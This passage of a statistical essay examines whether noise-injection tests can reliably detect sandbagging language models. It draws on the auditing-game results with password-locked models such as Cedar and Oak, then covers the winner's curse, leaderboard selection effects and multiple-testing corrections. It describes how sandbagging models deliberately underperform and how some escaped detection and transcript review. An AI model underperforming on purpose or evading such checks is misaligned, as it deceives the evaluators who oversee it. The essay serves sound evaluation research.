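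A sandbagging model scores lower than the same model would if it tried, so comparing the two sets a low baseline against a high one. The low baseline would tend to have the larger ratio even if the noise only shuffled answers. An auditor therefore can't use the range of 1.00 to 1.14 for standard models to judge what is normal for a model that starts at 25%. A fair null model is a truly weak model with the same baseline accuracy, tested with the same number of copies on the same benchmark. Against 500 independent copies of such a model, a ratio of 1.18 at a baseline of 25% would be unusually low.

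The number of questions matters as much as the baseline. For the model at 25%, the formula gives an expected ratio of 1.96 on 30 questions and 1.17 on 1,000. Tice and colleagues ran some of their tests on small samples of GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems. Chance produces higher ratios on these samples than on a long benchmark.

These figures also depend on the auditor knowing the true baseline. If the auditor measures it once on 100 questions, a guessing model scores 19 or less about one time in ten. Dividing the usual best score of 38.7 by 19 gives a ratio above 2, even though the original and all its copies are only guessing. Measuring the baseline several times takes little compute compared with scoring 500 noised copies.

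### What changes when the copies resemble each other

Noised copies of one model are not independent, as the table of standard models suggests. Some of those models had ratios of about 1.00. With 500 independent copies on 100 questions, a ratio that low would be practically impossible unless the baseline was close to 100%. A very long benchmark could also explain it. Otherwise, the copies must have answered much like the original or been too damaged to outscore it.

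Suppose the scores of any two copies have a correlation ρ, and that the unnoised model's score is correlated with theirs in the same way. The shared part then roughly cancels, and the ratio's excess over 1 shrinks by the same factor as the excess of the best score, √(1 − ρ). On 100 questions with 500 copies:

| Correlation ρ | Expected ratio at 25% | Expected ratio at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
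| 1/3 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

An auditor can roughly estimate ρ by counting the questions that only one of two copies gets right. If all questions are equally hard and the model's accuracy is 25%, the average is 37.5 such questions out of 100 when the copies are independent and 7.5 when ρ = 0.8.

Assuming independence also overstates how many copies could get the best score. Heavy noise severely degrades a model's performance, so copies at the upper noise levels may never come close. This has only a modest effect, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of copies. If only 50 of the 500 copies are competitive, the expected ratio at 25% falls from 1.53 to 1.39, a smaller change than a correlation of 0.8 makes.

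At a baseline of 25%, a ratio of 1.4 looks ordinary if the 500 copies are independent. If the correlation between copies is ρ = 0.8, luck would produce that ratio in only a few searches in a hundred, even with a baseline measured once. Correcting properly for the search can therefore make a result either more or less convincing.

### Scores below chance

The largest published ratio, 10.3, must come from a model that scored below 9.7% without noise, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. The model may have scored lower because it knows many of the answers and avoids them, or because it often refuses, rambles or uses a format the grader can't read.

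If the model gives a valid answer to every question, its low score is already strong evidence, even without added noise. A model that is guessing has less than a one in eight million chance of getting five or fewer right out of 100. A model needs some information about which answers are correct to miss that consistently.

The improvement under noise is harder to interpret. Suppose the model scores 5%, and the noise destroys its knowledge of the answers but not its tendency to name one of the four answer letters. The damaged copy guesses and scores about 25%, a fivefold increase, even though the noise has exposed no hidden ability. The best of 500 such copies scores 38.7% on average, or 7.7 times the original score.

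This drift towards chance does not look like luck, either. If noise turns a fraction d of the answers into guesses, the expected accuracy is

5% × (1 − d) + 25% × d,

which rises steadily as d grows. Every seed would show the same upward trend, so repeating the experiment would confirm it. An auditor who corrected only for the number of trials would conclude that the effect was real. It is real, but it shows damage and not recovered skill.

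The alarm would still flag the right model if that model avoids correct answers on purpose, but it would be false if the model only has a formatting problem. Formatting can account for a large gap in performance. Oak, one of the sandbaggers built by Taylor and colleagues, underperformed on hacking challenges mainly by writing its tool calls in a form that the software couldn't parse. A benign model with the same defect would also score low, and noise that happened to disrupt the habit would raise its score.

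The absolute score of the best copy separates these cases better than the ratio does. A ratio of 10.3 from a baseline of 9% means a best score of 93%, which guessing does not reach. The same ratio from a baseline of 3.75% means a best score of about 39%, which is what the best of 500 guessing copies usually gets. When a model scores below chance on multiple-choice questions, the auditor should compare its best copy with the best copy of a guessing model. On 100 four-option questions, this sets the alarm threshold at 43 correct answers, whatever the baseline.

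Benchmarks with open-ended answers, such as GSM8k, largely avoid this problem, because a random number is almost never right. Their ratios are still unstable when the baseline is close to zero, since going from one correct answer to three gives a ratio of 3. Benign models with low baselines can also produce very large ratios. When Taylor and colleagues trained a benign model on a single example of a well-played game of noughts and crosses, its success rate rose from 5% to 59%. That ratio of nearly 12 is larger than any that noise produced in the sandbagging models. Unlike random noise, training on a demonstration teaches a model something, but the example shows that a large ratio alone is weak evidence about why a model scored low.

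### The test on better-disguised sandbaggers

After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a modified version of the noise test on its two sandbagging models. They added the noise to low-rank adaptors (small sets of extra weights attached to a model) instead of to every weight. They took the maximum over noise levels and seeds as before, but divided it by a baseline averaged over seeds, which guards against a single unlucky measurement. To check that the change was harmless, they first tested models that had simply been told to sandbag, and got ratios of about 2.

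The effect was far smaller on the models from the game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well, with a p-value of 0.018 for the difference. The ratios varied widely around both averages, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. The sandbagging average was below 1.14, the largest ratio for a standard model in the original experiments. If the ratios were roughly normally distributed, a cutoff at 1.14 would catch about a third of the sandbagging cases and raise a false alarm in about one in eleven of the others.

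The p-value does not show that the test works as a detector, since a difference between averages can be real and still too small to sort individual cases. It is also one result from a wide search. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* studied ten methods. If ten useless methods each produced an independent p-value, at least one would be 0.018 or lower in about 17% of such projects. However, this was not just any surprising result, because earlier work had predicted that sandbagging models would improve more.

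Baseline accuracy could explain part of the difference. Cedar, the model that sandbagged broadly, solved 31% of 78 hacking challenges by default and 58% with its password. If noise only shuffled its answers, 500 independent copies would give an expected ratio of about 1.5 with the lower baseline and 1.3 with the higher one. This gap of 0.2 is larger than the observed difference of 0.056. Correlation between copies would shrink the gap, but only a comparison matched on accuracy would show how much of the observed difference baseline accuracy leaves unexplained.

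Two of Cedar's best results show why the matching matters. Its ratio reached 1.25 on both BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Elsewhere in the study, its default accuracy was 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and 37% on GPQA Diamond. With those accuracies and 200 questions, the best of 500 independent copies would reach a ratio of about 1.12 on BIG-Bench Hard and 1.28 on GPQA Diamond by luck. The BIG-Bench Hard result is therefore well above chance, while chance could explain the GPQA Diamond result. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance ratios fall to 1.06 and 1.13, and both results are well above them. A 25% relative improvement would also bring Cedar to 94% and 46%, about as accurate as with its password, so the noise may have succeeded in eliciting its hidden ability.

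Noise often raised the models' accuracy even when the password was on and they were not sandbagging, though usually by somewhat less. Oak gained noticeably on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where the red team had not meant it to sandbag. On BIG-Bench Hard it scored 80%, against 88% for the model it came from, so its training had apparently lowered its performance in a way that noise could reverse.

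Taylor and colleagues then compared each ratio with the accuracy the model had lost relative to the original Llama model. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects any underperformance, intended or not. This contradicts the premise that only sandbagging makes a model improve under noise.

The correlation probably overstates how well noise measures lost ability, because the loss and the ratio are both calculated from the same baseline. If the baseline is low through bad luck, the loss looks larger and the ratio rises. Even when a low baseline is measured correctly, luck alone gives a higher ratio. Averaging the baseline over seeds reduces only the first problem. To show that noise recovers lost ability, one would first have to subtract the ratio expected by chance at each baseline.

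Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, give a reason to expect this result. They think a password-locked model is not structurally different from a benign model that nobody has prompted well, since both do better under some condition the evaluator hasn't found. If so, no measurement of how much a model improves can tell them apart. This is acceptable to an auditor who only wants to find the model's full ability, but the AI Security Institute still wants to detect sandbagging because it could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

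Taylor and Bloom suspect that their final models did not represent themselves as sandbagging, because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model directly. A model that underperforms because it was told to, or because it decided to, has to carry out a plan while it answers, and noise may disrupt a plan more easily than a trained imitation. The ratios of about 2 for prompted sandbaggers are consistent with this. We don't know which kind of model a real sandbagger would resemble, so the weak result on two password-locked models does not show that the noise test fails in general, though it does show that a small ratio is not evidence of honesty.

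### Mistral Large and the unlucky baseline

Tice and colleagues' most striking experiment tested Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperforms without being told to. Without noise, it answered 20 of 30 questions correctly (66.6%). The best noised copy answered all 30 correctly. The improvement ratio is 1.5, about the same as for the best of 500 copies that guess at random on 100 questions, where the baseline is 25%.

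Here, however, searching many copies is not enough to explain the result. If the model's true accuracy is two thirds and each answer is an independent draw, a single copy gets all 30 right with probability (2/3)^30, or about 5 in a million. A search of 500 copies would find a perfect score about 0.3% of the time. Even after fully correcting for the number of trials, an auditor would have good reason to think that something had changed.

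The real figure is probably even lower, because for a given average accuracy, a perfect score is most likely when all the questions are equally hard. If the model instead always got 15 questions right and had a one-in-three chance on each of the others, its average would still be two thirds, but fewer than one in 20,000 searches would produce a perfect score. Any correlation between the copies would make a perfect score rarer still.

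The weak point is the baseline. If the model's true accuracy is 80% and it scored low by chance in the run without noise, a single noisy copy gets a perfect score with probability 0.8^30, or about 0.12%, and at least one of 500 copies does so in 46% of searches. A perfect score would then be unsurprising, though the low score without noise would be unusual.

The 46% figure assumes that the bad run has already happened. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets 20 or fewer out of 30 right about 6% of the time, so the probability of both events is about 2.8%. No other true accuracy makes this probability much higher. Luck is therefore still an unlikely explanation, but it is ten times more likely than in the calculation with a fixed baseline.

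The number of times the researchers measured the baseline therefore matters a great deal. The 66.6% score matches a single run with 20 correct answers, and Tice and colleagues report no error bars for this experiment. One score without an error bar cannot show whether the run was unlucky. Five independent runs would nearly settle that question, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of averaging 20 or fewer correct answers across them.

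Repeating the run helps only if the model's answers vary. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. The model then always picks its most likely next word, so in principle every run is identical. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, an independent reproduction of the noise test, found that in practice the output isn't always the same. When it does repeat exactly, the copies with the least noise can serve as the repeated measurement. The baseline was not a fluke if they also score around 20, but it probably was if they scatter around 24.

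A control run with Mistral Large gave a ratio of 1.075, much less than 1.5. This counts in favour of the test, but only weakly if the control started near 93% accuracy, because a model that starts at 93% cannot exceed 1.075 even if the noise raises its accuracy to 100%. A control with a true accuracy of about two thirds would be more informative, because its ratio could reach about 1.5.

### Effects that luck cannot produce

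Tice and colleagues can reply that many of their effects are far above any chance level. Suppose a model scores 25% on 100 four-option questions and a noised copy scores 70%. A guessing model would score that high with a probability of less than one in 10^19, so even a billion copies would almost certainly not produce such a score. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the exact correlation between copies or the effective number of trials here. Drift towards chance doesn't explain the 70% score either, because it is so far above chance.

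Their other reply is that the noised Mistral Large scored better and its transcripts also changed. When the best of many similar copies wins by luck, it should reason much like the rest and happen to be right more often. A change in how the model works through the questions therefore suggests that the noise affected something that matters for its performance.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, the independent reproduction, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small public model, on 350 questions from GSM8k. It ran ten seeds at each of five noise levels, once with a normal prompt and once with a prompt to underperform. For some seeds, noise restored the underperforming model's normal ability. If a model's true accuracy were 25%, the best of 50 independent copies would gain only about five percentage points by luck on 350 questions.

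The model underperformed most often by skipping the step-by-step reasoning and guessing. Among the noised copies prompted to underperform, accuracy was closely tied to how often they did this. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise level. The gain in accuracy therefore came with a change in behaviour that anyone can check by counting the answers that contain no reasoning. In some seeds, a little noise made the underperforming model worse, but more of the same noise made it better. An auditor who stopped at the first decline would miss this improvement.

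Evidence of this kind addresses the objection about luck, but not the one about innocent causes. If a benign model skipped its reasoning because it misread an instruction, noise could also change its transcripts and raise its score. To call the model a sandbagger, the auditor needs evidence of intent in the original transcripts, such as a stated plan to do badly. Models trained to imitate a weaker one may show no such evidence, as the blue team found when it read Cedar's transcripts and judged Cedar the only model fit to deploy.

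## Why the best result overstates what is there

Even when a search finds a real effect, the best score usually overstates it, because picking the highest score favors results that were raised by chance. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It is a separate problem from false alarms, which report an effect where none exists.

### Where the overstatement comes from

Let μ_i be the true accuracy of noised copy i, and let X_i be its observed score. Suppose every score is unbiased, so that X_i equals μ_i on average. If W is the copy with the highest observed score, then

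E(X_W) ≥ max μ_i ≥ E(μ_W).

The first inequality holds because the winning score is never below the score of the truly best copy, so its average cannot be below that copy's true accuracy. The second holds because the winner's true accuracy cannot exceed the best copy's. The winner's expected error, E(X_W − μ_W), is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever luck can change which copy wins. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, so this bias comes entirely from selecting the highest score.

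If all 500 copies guess on 100 four-option questions, the best scores 38.7 on average, and its whole lead over the expected 25 is luck. If one copy has improved to a true accuracy of 40% and the auditor raises an alarm at 43, that copy reaches the threshold about 30% of the time. When it does, it scores 45.7 on average. The alarm is correct, but a true gain of 15 points looks like a gain of almost 21. A copy with a true accuracy of 60% would cross the threshold and have the top score almost every time, so its score would hardly be inflated. The overstatement is largest when effects are weak or many candidates are close together.

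Often the copies' true accuracies differ a little. If these differences are roughly normal with standard deviation τ, and measurement error has standard deviation σ, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose the copies' true scores have a standard deviation of τ = 2 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ = 4.3 points. The top scorer among 500 independent copies then leads the average by about 14 points, but fewer than three of those points reflect a real difference. Using four times as many questions halves σ. The lead shrinks to about 9 points, but about four of them are real, because the top scorer on a longer benchmark tends to be a better copy.

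*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests a noise model of this kind. A small language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop scored them on 8 to 256 examples. Across nine settings, the share of the best version's measured gain that remained on held-out examples was about what the noise model predicted.

### Models chosen because they scored low

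The same selection effect works in reverse on low scores. A model picked out for a low score has probably had some bad luck, so it will tend to do better next time even if nobody changes it. This is *regression to the mean*, and it matters for sandbagging tests because a disappointing score is a common reason to suspect a model.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 50% on 100 questions. The lowest of their 20 scores averages about 41. If the auditor reruns that version without adding noise, its expected score is 50, about 1.2 times the original. If the auditor instead tests 500 independent noised copies of it, the best score averages 65, about 1.6 times the original. The ratio would be 1.3 for a version that nobody had picked for its low score.

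The auditor should therefore measure the baseline again after choosing the model, on fresh questions if possible, and leave out the score that caused the suspicion. Running the same questions again removes the effect of bad luck in the answers, but those questions may still happen to suit the model poorly.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, describe how scores near the top of public leaderboards tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. For each of 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on a random half of the tasks and then scored the winner on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across the benchmarks.

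They also propose a correction that needs no new data. They draw many random samples of the tasks, each smaller than the full set, and rank the models again on each sample. The correction is how much higher the winner scores on its sample than on the full benchmark, averaged over the samples and rescaled to the full benchmark's size. In the split test, this reduced the error to 0.73 points. The samples have to be smaller because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the full benchmark has, can fail when several models are nearly tied.

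On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models both scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimated inflation was much larger on short benchmarks, reaching 3.86 points on one with 50 tasks. A benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve the inflation.

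The correction works well on average but is less reliable for any single winner. In simulations with known true scores, it reduced the average error from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical size of the error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. It can also overcorrect when the real gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

### What the best of many guessers would score

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose a simple guard against one version of this mistake. Researchers often try many prompts on the same questions, report the best score, and compare it with the accuracy of one random guesser. Yauney and Mimno compare it with the expected score of the best of t guessers, where t is the number of prompts. They call this the *maximum random baseline*. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the baseline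 is

(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t],

where the sum runs over all possible scores k. The term in square brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k right.

With 100 yes/no questions, the chance baseline for the best of ten prompts is 57.5% instead of 50%. With 200 prompts, it is about 64%. With 1,000 questions, raising the baseline to 57.5% would take more than 10,000 prompts.

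Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 choices of worked examples on 16 tasks with six small models, which they had compressed to make the tasks harder. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of 288 experiments but the maximum baseline in only 199. So 22% of the apparent successes were no better than the best of equally many random guessers. The share was lower in other groups' published results, between 3% and 10%, partly because the models were stronger or were tested with fewer prompts.

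They also tested whether beating each baseline predicts beating chance on held-out questions. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task, then predicted that it would beat chance on the rest if it had beaten the baseline. These predictions were right 82% of the time with the ordinary baseline and 79% with the maximum baseline. The ordinary baseline had an advantage because 73% of the chosen prompts did beat chance, so predicting success nearly every time is usually right. It also produced many more false positives.

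The maximum random baseline is too low for an alarm threshold because it is an average, which the best of t guessers exceeds about half the time. Yauney and Mimno's paper has a more useful formula for this purpose, the *order-statistic p-value*, which is the probability that the best of t guessers scores at least as high as the best prompt did. Both formulas assume independent guessers, and neither helps if the suspected model can do better than guessing by honest means.

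To use either one, a reader has to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 random conference papers on prompting with examples. Three said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those stated how many times its researchers had used the questions.

### The expected best score for a given budget

When the null model isn't simple guessing, the auditor has to estimate the expected maximum from data. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they tune a model by trying random settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) recommends reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried, because the method that scores best after five attempts can fall behind another after fifty.

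Their estimator starts with B observed scores, sorted so that v_1 is the lowest and v_B the highest. For a budget of n attempts, it is

Σ v_j × [(j/B)^n − ((j − 1)/B)^n].

This is the average maximum of n scores drawn from the observed ones with replacement. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it is too low on average. A draw with replacement can pick the same score twice and miss the highest one. With 50 scores and a budget of 50, it misses the highest score 36% of the time. Tang and colleagues draw without replacement instead, which removes the bias:

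Σ v_j × C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When n = B, this is simply the highest observed score.

The bias can change which model appears better. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 scores, the first estimator ranked the wrong model higher at budgets of 20 to 25. Confidence intervals were a worse problem. When the team resampled 50 scores to build nominal 95% intervals for the expected maximum, only about 70% of the intervals contained the true value at a budget of 20.

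In a sandbagging test, underestimating the expected best score is the dangerous error because it makes the best noised copy look more surprising than it is. Suppose an auditor scores 50 copies of a benign model and uses the first estimator to predict the best of 500. The formula returns almost exactly the highest of the 50 scores. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 50 averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 500 averages 3.04. The unbiased estimator can't be computed for budgets larger than B, so the auditor would need at least 500 benign scores or an assumption about the tail.

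Even a correct curve of this kind does not remove the winner's curse, because it describes the score that a search of a given size would report, and that score includes luck. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish this score from how well the result of the search performs on fresh data. Someone who plans to use the result needs to know its performance on fresh data.

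### The argument over a public leaderboard

A dispute about Chatbot Arena shows how easy it is to confuse real differences with luck. Users of this leaderboard vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies tested many private versions there and published only the result they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

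In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points according to the main text, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. They also submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

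LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated that the boost from choosing among 50 versions is about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this boost fades as users keep voting. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

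Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more important objection that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and so mixed luck with real differences between versions. If a company tests 20 versions and one really is better, choosing it is not a mistake, and only the part of its lead that comes from having a limited number of votes is inflation.

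Most of the numbers are compatible. The intervals for the identical copies extend about 21 points each way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then average about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 a little over 20. More votes reduce the standard error, so the operators can get a smaller boost from 50 versions. The operators say the two copies differed only by chance. This also supports Singh and colleagues' complaint, because choosing the better of two such scores just selects the luckier one, although the 50 and 100 points are not estimates of luck alone.

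Similarly, some noised copies really are better than others. An auditor who uses the best-scoring copy keeps whatever real advantage it has, but needs fresh data to measure that advantage.

### When the largest value is the one you want

Sometimes the maximum is the quantity of interest. A developer who expects 100,000 attempts to misuse a model wants to know how dangerous the worst of them will be, which is hard to judge from a typical attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this worst case from a much smaller test.

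They work with the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability p that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query that fails in one attempt may still succeed once in 1,000. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small values.
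3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Set S = 1/n for the n queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

The method assumes the thin-tailed case of extreme-value theory, in which the far tail becomes a straight line on this scale. This means that ln p shrinks towards zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^(−4) and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^(−3), the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^(−2.25) for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.69), or about 2%, for the worst of 100,000.

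Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

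A worst-case forecast misses risk that is spread across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test queries.

Their forecasts depend on ten data points and have no error bars. They also assume that future users will ask the same kinds of questions, although attackers adapt. The tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries would extend the straight line far beyond the range anyone has checked.

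### Why rare outputs need accurate scoring

As with elicitation, these forecasts need no benign model for comparison, because a dangerous answer matters whatever its cause. But they do need accurate probabilities, which the winner's curse makes hard to get. Suppose 10,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the developer estimates each one from 100 answers. The highest estimate will usually be 6% or 7%. A line fitted to the top ten estimates would be fitted to sampling error, and its forecast for a larger deployment would be too high. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by computing the exact probability that the model would give one fixed harmful answer, but this left out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, they instead sampled answers repeatedly and looked for a keyword, and the forecast of the worst probability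 was off by 0.17 on average.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling* to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They change the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and they sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, but it requires access to the model's weights.

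Their results also show that testing only one answer per request can miss many harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

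An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. It flagged answers for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on Olmo's answers is probably lower than one in 10,000. Its error rate could be different on other models, which may phrase their refusals differently. A person should read the flagged answers before anyone reports a rate of one in 10,000.

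### Testing the winner again

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to retest the winning copy, with exactly the same noise, on fresh questions. The new score has no selection bias because the auditor did not use it to choose the copy. It also needs no adjustment for the number of trials, provided the auditor retests only one copy and sets the threshold beforehand.

New questions are important when retesting the best result. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeating the original test will reproduce the original score, including any part of it that was due to luck. Drawing new noise at the same strength does not work either, because it creates a different copy of the model.

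When no fresh questions are available, the auditor can split the existing ones in advance, choose the winner on one half and judge it on the other. The table compares these designs for 500 independent copies, where 499 guess and one has a true accuracy of 40%:

| Design | Alarm threshold | False alarms if all copies guess | Improved copy triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on 100 questions | 43 of 100 | 3.2% | 30% |
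| Choose on 100 questions, retest on 100 fresh ones | 34 of 100 | 2.8% | about 54% |
| Choose on 50 questions, retest on the other 50 | 19 of 50 | 2.9% | under 20% |

Retesting on new questions adds one run to the 500 and nearly doubles the chance of catching the improved copy. It requires 100 unused questions of the same difficulty, which may be hard to get. An auditor who has 200 questions could instead score every copy on all of them. This would catch the improved copy about three times in four, but it would take nearly twice as many answers as the retest.

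Splitting a small benchmark is a poor way to detect an improved copy. With 50 questions, the improved copy usually scores below a lucky guesser in the first round, and the second round is also less precise. A split is more useful for estimating the size of an effect, since the held-out score is unbiased for the copy that won.

Averaging over many random splits of the data makes the result depend less on any one split. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of reporting the best prompt for 11 models on maths and law questions. In all four combinations of subject and search method, the plain maximum averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the mean of ten held-out scores. Some of this gap arises because prompts chosen using half the data are slightly worse.

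Their own method came much closer to their reference value, with average errors of at most 0.2 points. But both the method and the reference spread weight over all the prompts on the shortlist instead of choosing one. With their settings, a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to the shortlist's average and does not estimate how well the winning prompt will do.

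### Allowing for the selection with no new data

*Conditional inference* keeps all the data and changes the calculation instead. It uses the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. The simplest version uses p-values. If a trial's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the null model, then once we know it is the smallest, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the second smallest. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) derives the resulting test, which divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and treats the ratio as a new p-value. At the 5% level, the smallest p-value has to be less than a twentieth of the second smallest.

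When copies guess on 100 four-option questions, a best score of 43 just passes if the runner-up scored 39 (a ratio of 0.046) but fails if the runner-up scored 40 (a ratio of 0.094). These ratios are approximate because scores are whole numbers. The auditor doesn't need to count the trials, but the trials must be independent.

The conditional method often loses a severe amount of power. According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), it can outperform a correction that covers all trials only if some of the null p-values tend to be larger than chance alone would make them. Noise tests may well meet this condition, because heavily damaged copies score low and are unlikely to have the second-highest score, though a correction for 500 trials would still count them.

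Confidence intervals have a similar weakness. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that a conditional interval for the winner can become infinitely long when the top results are close. Andrews and colleagues (2024) limit its length by combining it with a wider interval that is valid for every candidate at once. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimates for top-ranked models and treatments by adding some randomness to the choice of winner, so the procedure may not select the highest score.

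Statisticians disagree about whether a confidence interval has to be reliable for the particular winner selected, or only on average over all the winners a procedure might select. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues for the stricter standard but accepts that it sometimes leaves almost no statistical power.

The stricter standard can miss hidden ability when more than one copy reveals it. Suppose noise unlocks the ability in two copies, which score 70 and 69 out of 100 while the rest guess. Luck could not plausibly produce either score, but the ratio of their p-values is about 0.15, so the conditional test does not find the higher score significant. The second high score is further evidence of hidden ability, yet it makes this test less likely to detect it. To find out whether any result in the search is real, an auditor has to test all the trials together.

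## Correcting the alarm threshold for the number of trials

The simplest way to test all the trials together is to demand stronger evidence from each one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate the auditor will accept, usually 5%, by the number of trials N, and raises an alarm if any trial's p-value is no larger than the result. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For independent trials, the *Šidák correction* gives the exact per-trial rate by solving 1 − (1 − a)^N = 0.05 for a:

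a = 1 − 0.95^(1/N).

With one normally distributed trial, an error rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. To keep the overall rate at 5% across 500 trials, the Bonferroni correction uses a rate of 0.0100% per trial and the Šidák correction uses 0.0103%, which puts the threshold at 3.72 and 3.71 standard deviations, respectively. On the auditor's 100 four-option questions, the exact binomial threshold rises from 33 correct answers to 43. Two copies that score 70 and 69 are both well above this threshold, so a second high score no longer counts against the first.

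### One suspect or many

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests, called the family. If the family is all the trials on one benign model, this is the overall false-alarm rate. It is the right rate to control when testing a single model for hidden behavior, because one false alarm is enough to flag the model wrongly.

An auditor with hundreds of models may instead want to know which ones deserve a closer look, and accept a few wasted investigations. For this purpose, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero if there are none. It equals the family-wise rate when every model is benign, and is smaller otherwise. For an auditor with one benign model, controlling the false discovery rate is therefore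 as strict as controlling the family-wise rate, because any alarm is false and the expected share of false alarms is the chance of raising one.

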